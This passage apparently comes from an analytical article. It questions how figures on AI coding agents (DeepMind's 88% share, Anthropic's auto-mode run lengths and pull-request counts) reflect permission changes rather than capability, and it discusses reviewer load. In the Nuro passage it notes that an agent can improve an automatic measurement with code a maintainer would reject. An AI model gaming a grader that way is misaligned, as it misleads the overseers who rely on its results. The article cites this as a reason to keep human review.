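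The 88% is best understood as a measure of how people and agents divide the work. It doesn't measure throughput, because it could stay the same while the number of changes doubled. It also doesn't directly measure capability, because DeepMind could lower it by telling engineers to stop helping. To measure capability, DeepMind could have agents do each task in a random sample twice, in separate sandboxes, once with an engineer's help and once without. Reviewers would then judge the results without knowing which ones had help.

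### Longer runs and more pull requests

Anthropic's figures for auto mode raise a similar problem. Vorwerck reports that, across all use of Claude Code, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. She attributes this to sessions pausing less often.

When a harness asks for approval less often, the longer runs that follow mostly reflect a change in permission. If an agent used to stop for approval every two minutes and the harness drops eight of every nine prompts, it will run for 18 minutes at a time with the same model. The run lengths in Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy are ambiguous for the same reason. Longer runs would be evidence of greater capability if the agent's permissions stayed the same throughout the study and people accepted harder work from it by the end.

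Permission can still let an agent use abilities it already had. At Nuro, agents work overnight on the software that drives the cars. An agent studies cases where the software failed to detect something, drafts a proposal, runs experiments and tries again. Zhou, the engineer whose agent left three pull requests by morning, says only auto mode makes this kind of work possible.

Nuro chooses tasks with a clear measure of success. Another team there has agents reduce a program's memory use. The measurement serves as an automatic grader all night, and an engineer reviews the result only in the morning. METR's study is a good reason to keep that review, because an agent can improve a measurement with code that a maintainer would reject.

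Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode ship 25% more pull requests, which is a measure of throughput, but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison. The number could rise because agents finish more work, because they split the same work into smaller pieces, or because people start more sessions when each one needs less attention.

The meaning of "ship" also matters. If it means opening a pull request, a 25% increase gains customers nothing when the share that reviewers merge falls by a fifth. A team that used to open 100 pull requests a month and merge 75% of them would still merge 75 if it now opened 125 and merged 60%. If "ship" means merging, the figure includes the reviewers' decisions but doesn't show whether they read the extra work as carefully.

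The two figures differ so much partly because a prompt can interrupt a run without delaying it for long. If an engineer clicks "approve" within two seconds, the uninterrupted stretch ends but the agent loses almost no time. Removing a hundred such prompts could greatly lengthen the average run but add only a few minutes of work a day. The figures also cover different groups of users, so their ratio would be meaningless.

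More pull requests also mean more work for reviewers. If a team's reviewers were busy 70% of the time and each review takes as long as before, 25% more pull requests would keep them busy 87.5% of the time. The average wait for a review would then triple, according to the queueing formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, so fixes would take longer to be merged even though the agents had become more productive.
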